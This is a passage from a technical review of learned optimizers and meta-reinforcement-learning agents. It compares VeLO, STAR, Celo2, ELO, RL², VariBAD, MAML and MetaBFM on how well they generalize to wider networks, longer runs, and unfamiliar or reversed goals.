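Reinforcement learning gave the least clear result. Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a simulated four-legged robot, with a reward for moving to the right. When the gradients came from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the robot learned to walk but earned much less reward than with Adam. When the gradients came from evolution strategies, it only stood still. They attribute this to a local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights makes performance worse. But an optimizer that ignored the signal might also leave the robot standing still.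 Comparing the weight changes under a reward for moving right with those under a reward for moving left would show which explanation is correct, but they did not report such a comparison.

### An independent test of VeLO

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with hand-written optimizers on four workloads from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes benchmarks. They gave each optimizer a time limit and recorded when it reached a set score on the training data. The hand-written optimizers ran with default settings. VeLO ran once with enough steps to fill the time limit and once with three-quarters as many. The table gives the times in seconds.

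| Workload | Adam | VeLO, full step count | VeLO, 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | 3,746 | not reached | 6,088 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 5,817 | not reached | not reached |
| Classifying photographs | 48,341 | not reached | not reached |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 9,277 | 13,215 | not reached |

Adam reached every target and was faster than VeLO on the targets both reached. VeLO reached different targets depending on the number of steps declared, so Rezk and colleagues conclude that it has a setting users must tune after all. When too few steps were declared, VeLO lowered the loss quickly but ended with a worse result.

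These results don't show that VeLO was insensitive to the objective. It missed the target on the advertising workload, but in a separate comparison with a fixed number of steps, its training loss there was nearly as low as the best optimizer's (0.1229 against 0.1220). On held-out data, VeLO reached three of the four targets and Adam reached only one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO benefited from fitting the training data less closely, and that its slower steps had the same effect as stopping early.

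The two teams also got conflicting results on the molecule workload. Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam on six MLCommons tasks, and VeLO did worse only on the molecule network. In the fixed-step comparison by Rezk and colleagues, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on that workload. Metz and colleagues used the best of 20 settings for Adam, while Rezk and colleagues used one default setting with a different learning-rate schedule. Optimizer rankings can evidently depend on such choices, so small differences are a poor guide to how well an update rule generalizes.

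### Adding a hand-written step

Other researchers changed the design of the optimizer instead of the amount of meta-training. Harrison and colleagues started from a simple model of why a learned rule diverges. Take a single weight $w$ whose loss is $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, so the best value is 0 and the gradient is $hw$. The update has a hand-written part, which multiplies the gradient by $\alpha$, and a learned part, which multiplies it by $P$:

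$$w_{t+1} = w_t - (\alpha + P)\,h\,w_t = \big(1 - (\alpha + P)\,h\big)\, w_t$$

The weight approaches 0 only if the factor in front of it lies between −1 and 1, which requires

$$-\alpha < P < \frac{2}{h} - \alpha$$

Suppose $h$ is 1, there is no hand-written part, and the learned part is slightly wrong, with $P = -0.0002$. The weight moves uphill, but it grows by only about half over 2,000 steps, so meta-training on runs of that length would barely penalize the error. Over 50,000 steps, the weight grows about 22,000-fold. Adding a hand-written part with $\alpha = 0.001$ would outweigh the error, and the weight would shrink to a fifth of its starting value in the first 2,000 steps.

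A larger $\alpha$ in the hand-written part lowers the upper limit on the learned part, above which the steps overshoot. STAR, the optimizer that Harrison and colleagues built, therefore uses weight decay during meta-training to keep the learned part small. It also divides the learned part's output by a running estimate of the gradient's size, as Adam does. In an idealized version of this division, the limit becomes $2/\sqrt{h} - \alpha$. For a steep loss with $h = 100$, the first term rises from 0.02 to 0.2.

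STAR has the same basic network as the 197-number optimizer, with six more numbers. Harrison and colleagues meta-trained it on the same clothing classifier, and it kept lowering the loss on all four unfamiliar networks, including a language model with 175 times as many parameters as the classifier. It also stayed stable for almost a hundred times as many steps as in meta-training. To get these results, the researchers had to choose a suitable amount of weight decay. They also caution that always moving downhill is guaranteed to reach the best solution only when the loss is bowl-shaped, and the losses of neural networks may not be.

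### Matching the step to the network's width

STAR doesn't address what happens when a network gets wider. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the signals from all units in the layer below. Suppose every signal has size 1 and an update changes each weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum. The sum rises by 0.128 if the unit has 128 inputs, but by about 8.2 if it has 8,192, and a change that large can disrupt the whole network. An optimizer that learned suitable steps on narrow networks will therefore take steps that are far too large on wide ones.

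Thérien and colleagues corrected this by dividing each hidden-layer weight's update by the number of inputs to the layer. They also adjusted the starting weights and the output layer. The scaling comes from the maximal update parametrization, an earlier theory about hand-written optimizers, and they proved that it also applies to the 197-number design and to VeLO's. They meta-trained both designs with and without the scaling, using image classifiers with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024, and tested them on 35 tasks.

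The versions without scaling diverged or stopped making progress as the networks got wider, in some cases at widths within the meta-training range when the data was different. With scaling, both designs trained networks of width 8,192 smoothly. On the widest version of five tasks, after 5,000 steps, the scaled 197-number optimizer had an average rank of 1.6 among six optimizers. A version of Adam with the same scaling averaged 2.6, ordinary AdamW (Adam with weight decay) averaged 3.8, and the unscaled learned optimizers averaged 5.2 and 5.8. AdamW was at some disadvantage because Thérien and colleagues tuned it at a width of 1,024 and did not retune it for each larger size.

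The scaled optimizers also remained stable in two settings where the theory doesn't predict it, on networks with 16 layers instead of 3 and in runs of 25,000 steps, 25 times as long as in meta-training. In the long runs, the best unscaled optimizer failed to lower the loss on one task, became unstable on another and diverged after 8,000 steps on a third. Thérien and colleagues suspect that the scaling keeps a network's internal signals steady in general, but they don't know the exact cause.

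### Leaving the step size to the user

Even with division by width, the learned rule determines how far each step goes. Celo, an optimizer Moudgil and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned both the update and the step-size schedule from 24 GPU-hours of meta-training. In their later work on Celo2, they attribute Celo's failure on large tasks to the learned schedule. Celo2 learns only the update, and the user sets the step size.

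The rule divides its raw output $\Delta$ for each weight matrix by the output's own typical size (the root mean square of its entries) and multiplies the result by the user's step size $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \, \frac{\Delta_t}{\lVert \Delta_t \rVert_{\text{rms}}}$$

However strange the gradient, the typical change to a weight from the learned rule is now $\eta_t$, and weight decay adds a further small term. The step can still point in a bad direction, but it can't grow into the runaway steps that ruined earlier optimizers. The division also discards information. Celo2, like Adam, would take almost exactly the same steps if every gradient in a run were ten times larger, so it can't use the overall strength of the feedback. The relative sizes of the gradients for different weights in a matrix still affect the steps.

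Celo2 needs more than this division to perform at its best. The full version applies orthogonalization before the division, a standard procedure that evens out an update's strength across directions so that a few don't dominate. It uses ordinary AdamW for the embeddings (the weights that represent words) and all weights that don't form a matrix.

Celo2 trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably and reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW or VeLO. In its longest run, it trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times as many as in the longest meta-training run, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, it performed about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behavior keeps changing the training data, which never happened in Celo2's meta-training on small images.

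The user still has to do considerable work to choose the step size. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven step sizes on each task, and the best one was 23 times larger for a language model of 30 million parameters (0.000464) than for one of 1.3 billion (0.00002). VeLO was largely meant to find the right scale for a new problem without the user's help.

In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) later compared several learned optimizers on 12 unfamiliar tasks, using recommended settings for Celo2 instead of tuning it on each task. On average, Celo2 did 6 percent worse than Adam with default settings. On one image classifier, it reached 16 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for Adam. The step size there was 0.001, the highest value in the range that Moudgil and colleagues searched, and it had proved too high for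 their small language model. Celo2's updates probably had a usable direction but were too large, like those of the diverging rule in the single-weight example. Confirming this would require a rerun with other step sizes.

### Meta-training on longer runs

A different approach keeps the optimizer's design and changes its meta-training. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) points out that meta-training usually starts every run from random weights. The optimizer therefore gets a lot of training on the early part of a run but little on the later part, where small errors have built up and failures are more common. Their method, ELO, stores the state of a run at its lowest loss, often just before the loss levels off or climbs. In the setting they chose, 80 percent of later runs resume from a stored state.

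On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because an optimizer that has not yet learned to take sensible steps learns nothing useful from difficult situations. ELO therefore begins by training the learned rule to imitate a hand-written optimizer. The imitation loss scores the direction of each update separately from its size and gives direction more than twice the weight. Meta-training then gradually shifts from imitation to the ordinary goal of lowering the task loss, so the learned optimizer can end up better than the hand-written one.

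The 197-number design improved most. When Huang and colleagues used it to train a large image classifier for 50,000 steps, accuracy was 32 percent with ordinary meta-training and 75 percent with ELO, compared with 74 percent for tuned AdamW. ELO raised Celo2's accuracy from 75.9 to 76.4 percent. The two versions of the 197-number design are almost the same rule with different values for those numbers, so the earlier failure on long runs came from the meta-training rather than a fixed limit of the design.

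With ELO, Celo2 beat Muon, a strong recent hand-written optimizer that uses momentum and orthogonalization, on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but it lost to Muon on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues report that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-written ones do. They meta-trained on only four tiny image tasks and expect that larger tasks, or the width scaling of Thérien and colleagues, would help.

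### Recombining past gradients

Choi and colleagues limit the learned part further still. Their optimizer stores averages $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ of past gradients over successive stretches of time, from the latest step back to the distant past. For each group of up to 256 weights, a neural network chooses how much each average contributes:

$$\Delta w = -s \sum_h a_h S_h, \qquad a_h > 0, \quad \sum_h a_h = 1, \quad 0 < s < 2$$

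Whatever the network has learned, each update is a positively weighted combination of downhill directions that the training run has already produced. The update can still point uphill for a while, as momentum can, if the loss has changed shape since the older gradients were computed. The overall scale $s$ also has an upper limit.

Meta-training took less than one GPU-hour, on four networks with at most 8,450 parameters. Over the 12 unfamiliar tasks, the optimizer did 5.3 percent better on average than Adam with default settings, although it had help on the two language models, where Adam trained the embeddings and output layers. VeLO beat default Adam by 4.5 percent and the scaled optimizer of Thérien and colleagues beat it by 0.4 percent. Gradient descent with momentum beat it by 3.7 percent once Choi and colleagues had tuned it for each task, so the learned optimizer's advantage over a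 well-tuned hand-written rule was modest.

In the largest test, on a language model with 110 million parameters, the learned optimizer and Adam both finished with a loss of 7.41. A model 25 times smaller reached losses between 3.4 and 3.7, so the tie may mostly mean that neither optimizer trained the larger model well.

### Switching to a hand-written rule

*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Premont-Schwarz, Vitkuu and Feyereisl, 2022) proposes a safeguard that lets the learned rule run freely and steps in if it does badly, whereas the designs above all restrain the rule in advance. The method keeps a hand-written optimizer alongside the learned one and switches between them based on estimates of the loss each would reach. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the combination converges even if the learned optimizer alone would not.

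This kind of guard suits the typical failures of learned optimizers, because both divergence and stalling show up in the loss. It compares losses on the current objective, so it would still work after the user changed that objective, and it doesn't need to detect that a problem is unfamiliar. However, the comparison takes extra computation, and a guard that compared losses only a few steps ahead could switch away from VeLO during one of its temporary rises in loss.

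### How much of the generality is learned?

The learned optimizers that generalize furthest use hand-written parts to handle the changes that broke earlier optimizers. STAR adds a step that keeps the update pointing downhill, Thérien and colleagues use a fixed formula to account for network width, and Celo2 has the user supply the step size. The learned part only has to turn recent gradients into a good direction, a narrower task that seems to change less from one problem to another.

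The learned part of an optimizer may contribute little on unfamiliar problems. Moudgil and colleagues compared one version of Celo2 with Muon on a 124-million-parameter language model. The two methods differed only in that Celo2 orthogonalized the output of its learned network, while Muon orthogonalized plain momentum. The final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. The default version of Celo2 scored 3.3679, slightly worse than Muon. On this task, nearly all of the performance came from human-designed parts that the two optimizers shared.

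Other experiments suggest that the learned part contributes more. Moudgil and colleagues also tested a simpler Celo2 without orthogonalization or AdamW, in which the learned network updates every weight. It trained the same language model stably, although less well. Choi and colleagues replaced their network's choices with equal weights for all stored gradients and fixed the overall scale at 1. All three runs on an image classifier then diverged, while all three runs with the learned weights finished.

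The quality of meta-training matters as well as the amount. Moudgil and colleagues randomly rescaled the weights of the networks used in Celo2's meta-training, which exposed the optimizer to a much wider range of gradients. Without this rescaling, Celo2's loss on a small language model was 4.42 instead of 3.81. ELO also draws on hand-written knowledge, but it uses a hand-written optimizer only as a teacher during meta-training, not as part of the finished rule.

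VeLO is the main exception to the pattern. Its update directions, step sizes and schedule are all learned, yet it came second in the test by Choi and colleagues without any tuning. But those 12 tasks were small, and VeLO's meta-training had covered networks of similar size. Learning all three can work well close to the meta-training distribution if that distribution is very broad. VeLO's weaknesses appear with larger models, longer runs and networks that have already been trained.

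### Feedback that changes or conflicts

Researchers have tested learned optimizers on new architectures, new kinds of data, wider and deeper networks, longer runs and reinforcement learning gradients. In these tests, the loss or reward function stayed the same throughout each run, and nobody reported deliberately giving an optimizer false labels or reversing the objective partway through. How learned optimizers would respond to such feedback has to be inferred from their designs.

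False labels from the start of a run should make little difference to a learned optimizer. A loss computed on wrong labels still produces an ordinary gradient, and a rule that can train a network to label cats correctly should train it about as readily to label them as dogs. Like Adam, a learned optimizer receives only the average gradient for a batch, so contradictory labels mostly cancel before they reach it. If half of the examples in a batch label a picture a cat and half label it a dog, the average gradient pushes the network toward even odds.

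Reversing the objective partway through is a harder test because optimizers rely on past gradients. Suppose the gradient for some weight has long been +1 and suddenly becomes −1. Adam's running average usually keeps 90 percent of its old value at each step, so it changes sign after 7 steps. Celo2's learned network receives three such averages, which keep 90, 99 and 99.9 percent and change sign after 7, 69 and 693 steps. For several hundred steps, the network would receive averages that point strongly in opposite directions. Steady objectives rarely produce this combination for so long, so the network's response would depend on how it generalizes.

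Choi and colleagues' design allows a firmer prediction. One version stores only the last 63 gradients and combines them with positive weights. Sixty-three steps after a reversal, every stored gradient comes from the new objective, so the updates have to follow it. Another version keeps averages that cover the entire run, so old gradients never disappear and nothing in the formula limits how long they can delay the change. The two versions performed about equally well on Choi and colleagues' tests, so an ordinary benchmark gives no reason to prefer the one with the guaranteed response.

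Schedules can also make an optimizer slow to respond. Moudgil and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the step size smoothly to zero by the end of the run. After 90 percent of the steps in a plain cosine schedule, the step size is about 2 percent of its maximum, and the remaining steps add up to less than 0.2 percent of the distance the weights could have traveled over the whole run. The optimizer still receives new gradients at that point but can barely act on them. With Celo2, the user can raise the step size again. VeLO's schedule is learned, but the user can restart it by setting the step count back to zero. When Metz and colleagues extended finished runs this way and kept the rest of the optimizer's state, the method came first in 25 percent of cases. Only declaring a larger total number of steps came first more often.

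## Do agents that learn through memory adapt to unfamiliar goals?

A learned optimizer receives the gradient of the user's objective at every step, even if nobody anticipated that objective. A memory-based agent receives only a reward, which is one of several inputs to a network with fixed weights, and meta-training determines how the network uses it. In experiments from 2021, the usual memory-based agents did not adapt to goals outside their training range. Newer agents, trained on far more varied tasks, can learn some unfamiliar tasks through memory alone, but training in varied surroundings doesn't make up for a lack of variety in the rewards.

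### How RL², VariBAD and MAML adapt

RL² keeps everything it learns about a task in the internal state of one recurrent network. VariBAD uses two networks. The first compresses the agent's experience into a short list of numbers, which serves as a belief about the task. Researchers train this network to predict how the environment will behave. The second network, the policy, chooses an action based on the current situation and the belief. Both networks keep the same weights at test time, so a new goal can affect behavior only through the belief.

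MAML instead updates the agent's weights at test time, using policy gradients computed from the rewards of its attempts. The agent therefore doesn't need an internal state that can represent the unfamiliar goal, but it needs rewards that are higher for better attempts.

### A test on goals outside the training range

Xiong and colleagues compared the three methods by meta-training on one range of goals in each domain and testing on a separate range. They used five kinds of test.

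- In dense navigation, the agent starts at the center of a circle and must find a goal on the edge. The reward is minus the distance to the goal. The circle has four quarters, which gives 12 pairs with different training and test quarters.
- Sparse navigation is the same, except that the reward is zero unless the agent is close to the goal.
- A simulated two-legged "cheetah" must run at a target speed. There are six ranges of speed, three of them backward.
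- A cheetah trained to hold a target speed must run as far as possible in a given direction.
- An agent trained to run with the cheetah's body must run with that of a four-legged "ant", or the reverse.

Raw returns are hard to compare across methods and tasks, so they defined a consistency score:

$$c_{\text{score}} = \frac{R_{\text{adapted}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

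Here $R_{\text{adapted}}$ is the return of the meta-trained agent after it adapts to the test task, $R_{\text{untrained}}$ is the return of the same network with random weights, and $R_{\text{scratch}}$ is the return after ordinary training on the test task from those random weights. Suppose the untrained network earns −100, training from scratch brings it to −20, and the meta-trained agent reaches −60. The score is 40/80, or 0.5, because the agent improved on the untrained network half as much as training from scratch did. If the agent had ended at −140, the score would be −0.5. A negative score means the agent did worse than the untrained network.

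The consistency rate compares speed:

$$c_{\text{rate}} = \frac{t_{\text{scratch}}}{t_{\text{adapted}}}$$

Each $t$ is the amount of experience needed to reach peak performance. A rate of 2 means the meta-trained agent needed half as much experience as one starting from scratch, and a rate below 1 means meta-training slowed learning.

The table gives average scores over all the unfamiliar pairs. "Fixed" means that the agent adapted only through memory, as its designers intended.

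| Method | Dense navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah speed | Speed to direction | Between cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², gradient training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, gradient training | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

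The fixed agents had only a few attempts at each task, while the other methods had between 2 and 10 million steps. Still, RL² ended up worse than an untrained network in dense navigation, where the agent gets information about the goal at every step.

A rough calculation suggests that this happened because the reward hardly affected where RL² went. The calculation assumes that the untrained agent stays at the center, at distance 1 from every goal, and that the agent trained from scratch sits on the goal. A third agent that ignored the reward and always went to the middle of its training quarter would be an average distance of 1.57 from goals in the other three quarters, giving it a score of −0.57. RL² scored close to that, at −0.49. The score alone can't prove this explanation, because Xiong and colleagues didn't change the reward while holding everything else fixed.

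### Ordinary training restored much of the lost adaptation

Xiong and colleagues then used gradient descent to fine-tune all the weights of RL² and VariBAD on the test task. On dense navigation, RL²'s score rose from −0.49 to 0.52 and VariBAD's from −0.20 to 0.91, above MAML's score. The networks could therefore represent much better behavior for the new goals, but the agents could not reach it through memory alone. This fine-tuning is an outer correction, meaning ordinary retraining from outside that bypasses the agent's learned way of adapting.

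With gradient training, the agents lost the speed that meta-training was supposed to provide. On most of the unfamiliar dense navigation pairs, RL² and VariBAD had consistency rates below 1, meaning they learned more slowly than a network starting from scratch. Someone also has to notice that the task is unfamiliar and switch the training on, because leaving it on all the time caused a dip in performance on some familiar tasks.

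Xiong and colleagues instead continued meta-training on many tasks from the new range. On dense navigation, RL² then scored 0.84 and VariBAD 0.99, relative to meta-training from scratch on that range. None of the methods learned the new range faster than an agent that had never trained on the old one.

### Why MAML scored zero on sparse navigation

MAML, the method with the theoretical claim to consistency, learned nothing on sparse navigation. An agent meta-trained on one side of the circle kept searching a small area on that side. Although its update rule would have used a reward if it had found one, every attempt there earned zero, and the gradients of all its parameters stayed at zero throughout adaptation.

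MAML still had very high consistency rates on this task because an agent that never improves reaches its peak immediately, so the rate means little without the score.

VariBAD had the same problem while its weights were fixed. An agent trained to go left followed the same path left when the goal was on the right. Once gradient training began, the agent started to wander before it had received any reward, and it sometimes found the goal. Xiong and colleagues point out that two parts of VariBAD keep changing without reward. The belief network learns to predict the new surroundings, and another network revises its estimates of future reward. Both changes can alter the agent's behavior, but nothing directs them toward the goal, which may be why VariBAD still scored only 0.29.

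### Reversing the odds

These experiments used small networks, each trained on a narrow range of goals. Much of the later work is called in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that choose actions based on the current situation and a context, such as a record of past attempts, and that perform better as they get more relevant context.

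*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which agents had ten levers and 100 pulls. In training, the reward was more likely to be under an odd-numbered lever 95 percent of the time. In the test, the even-numbered levers had this advantage. The paper's new method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer to predict the next action in records of another algorithm's learning. RL² learned the familiar version of the task but did worse than Algorithm Distillation on the reversed one.

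The difference probably arose because those records came from UCB, a hand-written method that starts with no preference among levers, so the transformer saw many early pulls on even levers. RL² was trained to maximize reward, and it could earn more by trying odd levers first. Even levers paid in 5 percent of the training tasks, so an ideal Bayesian learner would eventually have adapted. RL² may have been able to adapt too, but not within 100 pulls. In its original experiments, *RL²* (2016) drew each lever's chance of paying out uniformly between 0 and 1, which gave the agent no reason to favor any lever at the start.

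*Connect the Dots* (2026) analyzes how such a preference arises in a simpler problem with two contexts and two actions. The log-odds of choosing the first action, with probability $p$, are

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = (w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2) + (b_1 - b_2)$$

The first bracket depends on the context $z$, and the second is a preference that applies in every context. Suppose the context contributes +1 or −1 and the fixed preference is 2. The log-odds of the first action are 3 or 1, so the agent picks it with probability 95 or 73 percent. The agent responds to the context but still usually picks the first action. The paper proves that a basic policy-gradient method learns to use the context if the training tasks are balanced enough. If one action is right too often, training strengthens the fixed preference, and the agent generalizes poorly.

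Memory-based agents can also learn subtler regularities than a favorite lever. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023), people and recurrent agents uncovered red tiles on a 7 by 7 board while avoiding blue ones. Some boards followed a simple rule, such as symmetry, and others had nearly the same statistics but no rule. People did better on the boards with rules, while the agents did slightly better on the others, even though separate agents had trained on each kind. The test boards came from the training distributions, so the experiment doesn't measure adaptation to new goals, but it suggests that an agent can do well on tasks without learning the rule that generated them.

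### Training on many more tasks

In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) generated tasks with random rewards and random effects of actions, so a new task has little in common with an old one except that the agent should seek reward. They trained networks to predict the best action from the history so far and measured how far the prediction loss fell as the history grew. Every network trained on 128,000 sequences, but the number of different tasks used to generate them varied.

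On unseen tasks, the largest drop in loss was 17.9 percent for a network trained on 100 tasks, 38.0 percent for one trained on 1,000 and 84.4 percent for one trained on 10,000. Training on 128,000 tasks made almost no further difference. With 10,000 tasks or fewer, training for too long made the networks worse on unseen tasks while they kept improving on familiar ones. This fits the earlier result that transformers solve new regression problems only after training on enough different ones.

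The networks trained on more tasks were slower. On familiar tasks, the network trained on 100 tasks cut its loss by 80 percent within 1,000 steps, while the one trained on 128,000 tasks needed about 5,200. A short test on familiar tasks would therefore favor the network that adapts worst to new ones.

Wang and colleagues also trained a network only on random tasks and tested it on standard problems, again with fixed weights. On a scale from 0 for random actions to 100 for the best possible policy, it scored 100 on a cliff-walking task and between 73 and 92 on balancing a pendulum, depending on the strength of gravity. A network trained on a simpler family of random tasks scored 63 on cliff walking and 0 on the pendulum. The researchers had to adjust the rewards of the standard problems to get good results, and they tested only problems with at most 128 situations and five actions. The network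 could therefore learn new goals from reward if the reward came in a suitable form.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) reports similar transfer on a smaller scale. A transformer trained on random nine-state tasks improved its policy on an unseen cliff-walking task without any change to its weights. A hand-written loop fed each output back in as the parameters of the next policy.

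In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a 928-million-parameter agent on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings, and tested it on 46 other tasks from the same domains. In eight domains, the agent did as well starting with an empty memory as it did with expert demonstrations. It did worse without demonstrations on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, and on a benchmark with two robotic hands. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the agent's ability to explore is still limited. However, the demonstrations show the correct actions as well as the rewards, so the agent may have copied the expert instead of learning from reward.

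The agent's design matters as well as the amount of training. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on six types of grid-world task and found that they improved on four unseen types. Its modified version of Algorithm Distillation adapted faster than the methods it was compared with. *METTA* (2026) uses a memory that adapts at test time and reports a success-rate margin of up to about 40 percent on unseen families of Meta-World tasks. It also generalized better than RL², which the paper attributes to RL²'s more passive memory.

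### Many bodies but only one reward

An agent trained in many environments may still fail to follow an unfamiliar reward. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated walker on 10,000 variations of its body and the ground, always with the same reward for walking forward, and then rewarded it for other behavior. A standard memory-based agent coped with standing and running, which are close to walking, but did not follow the reward for walking backward, crouching, or walking in a crouch.

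This training did not require the agent to find out what the reward was for. The 10,000 variations gave it a reason to use its memory, but only to learn about its body and the ground. The agent resembles the single-weight rule that always moved to +1, because the goal was the same in every training task.

In a separate experiment on a grid with randomly arranged cells, Grigsby and colleagues varied the environments and reward functions independently. Training on more of either improved generalization, but the agent needed a wide mixture of both to do nearly as well on new tasks as on the tasks it had trained on.

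Sampling training goals evenly across the whole range may not be enough either. In *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021) show that PEARL, another agent that infers the task from experience, fell further short of the best possible return at high target velocities than at low ones, even though training had sampled all the velocities evenly. Their method searches for the reward function on which the agent does worst and trains on that. The user must write down the reward function for each new task, so the agent doesn't have to infer the goal from feedback.

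### Methods built for unfamiliar goals

MIER, an earlier method, separates learning what the task is from learning how to act (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*). It meta-trains a model that predicts rewards and, if the physics varies between tasks, the next state. Both the model and the policy take a short code as input. On a new task, gradient descent adjusts this code until the model's predictions fit. This is usually enough for familiar tasks, but an unfamiliar task can produce a code that the policy was not trained on.

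MIER therefore continues to train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning method. It reuses stored experience from the old tasks, replacing the original rewards with those the adapted model predicts for the new task. The agent needs only 200 to 400 steps of real experience on the new task, because old experience supplies most of the training data.

In one test, the cheetah trained at target speeds of up to 1.5 meters per second and then had to run at between 2.5 and 3. MIER outperformed all the other methods in the comparison. It also did much better than the others when an ant had to move in directions from a quarter of the circle left out of training. Performance still fell as the goals got further from the training range. MIER also needs to find some informative rewards. If every reward in those few hundred steps were zero, as in navigation with sparse rewards, there would be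 no evidence of where the goal was.

Later methods also rely on predictive models. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trained agents to run at lower target speeds and tested them at higher ones, where they beat the other methods compared. The paper attributes this to a model of the environment, since the physics of running is much the same at any speed. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model for agents that learn from recorded data. These agents can mistake the habits of whoever collected the data for features of the task, and a model that has to predict rewards and movements is less prone to this.

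Grigsby and colleagues' own agent, MetaBFM, works out the reward with a hand-written calculation. During training, it learns to describe each situation $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$, and it learns policies for many possible rewards of the form $\phi(s)^\top z$, where $z$ states how much each feature is worth. At test time it fits $z$ to the rewards it has received:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \left( r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z \right)^2$$

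Suppose the only feature were forward speed, and the agent had tried speeds of 1 and 2. If the rewards were 1 and 2, the fit would give $z = 1$, and the agent would use its policy for going forward. If the rewards were −1 and −2, the fit would give $z = -1$, and the agent would use its policy for going backward. Changing the sign of every reward changes the sign of $z^*$, whatever rewards the agent was trained on. But the agent will behave well only if it has learned a good policy for the new $z$.

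With this calculation, the walker adapted to all three rewards that the standard agent had failed to follow. It improved over many more attempts than the two it had for each task in training. But on the familiar walking reward, it was noticeably weaker than the standard agent. MetaBFM can also act like a standard agent, but the user has to choose between the two modes.

On Meta-World, MetaBFM matched the standard agent on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out tasks in both modes. Grigsby and colleagues then tested it with a simpler reward, for moving to a hidden target that it had been able to reach while exploring. MetaBFM kept improving over many attempts with the calculated $z^*$, but its success rate stayed near chance in the mode that follows rewards through memory.

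## Do learned reinforcement-learning rules follow unfamiliar rewards?

A memory-based agent stores how it acts and how it learns in the same network, so meta-training can build in habits that later rewards don't change. Learned reinforcement-learning rules separate the two, because meta-training produces only the rule, and each new agent starts with random weights and learns its task using that rule. The best rules all take reward as an input, and they can train agents on games and simulated robots very different from those in meta-training. Some learned losses don't take reward as an input, so they cannot follow a new reward even if they work well on the old one.

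### How a learned loss trains an agent

For a policy $\pi_w$ with weights $w$, the basic hand-written loss is $-R \log \pi_w(a)$. Reducing it makes an action $a$ more likely if the return $R$ was positive and less likely if it was negative. A learned loss $L_\theta$ is a neural network that takes the place of this formula:

$$w' = w - \alpha \, \nabla_w L_\theta(\tau, \pi_w)$$

Here $\tau$ is a record of the agent's recent experience. The learned network only scores the policy's outputs, and ordinary backpropagation turns that score into weight changes.

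The outer loop needs to find out which losses produce good agents. The method of *Evolved Policy Gradients*, EPG for short, uses evolution strategies and trains a whole agent with each noisy copy of the loss. MetaGenRL takes a shortcut through its critic $Q$, the network that estimates future reward. The policy takes one step with the learned loss, and the outer loop then follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \, Q\big(s, \pi_{w'}(s)\big)$$

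which shows how to alter the loss so that the updated policy chooses actions with a higher estimated reward in situation $s$.

Kirsch and colleagues expect this separation to improve generalization, partly because the loss can be much smaller than the agent. Their loss has about 15,000 parameters, compared with 384,000 for the policy and critic. The outer loop also can't write a finished policy into the agent, so overfitting to the training environments is harder. But a loss that receives a robot's position and movements can still encode a habit, such as favoring going right, just as a policy can.

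### A loss that works without reward

EPG's loss is computed from the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps, and in four tasks its inputs did not include reward. Two of these tasks used a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, with gravity, friction and body proportions that varied between agents. In the other two, robot arms had to reach a target.

Reward still guided the outer loop. To get meta-training started, the researchers mixed the learned loss with a hand-written one:

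$$\hat{L} = (1-\lambda)\, L_\theta + \lambda\, L_{\text{hand}}$$

They lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 over the first 500 of 5,000 rounds, after which the learned loss worked alone.

On all four tasks, agents trained with the learned loss learned faster and earned more reward than agents trained with PPO, which did use reward in training. *Evolved Policy Gradients* acknowledges that its PPO was only moderately tuned and that such methods perform poorly with the small batches in these tests. Both factors may have exaggerated the learned loss's advantage, but its agents still learned their tasks without using reward.

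They could do so because the purpose of each task never varied. Every hopper had to move forward, so the loss could favor forward movement. For the arms, the inputs included the target's position, so the loss could favor moving the hand closer to it.

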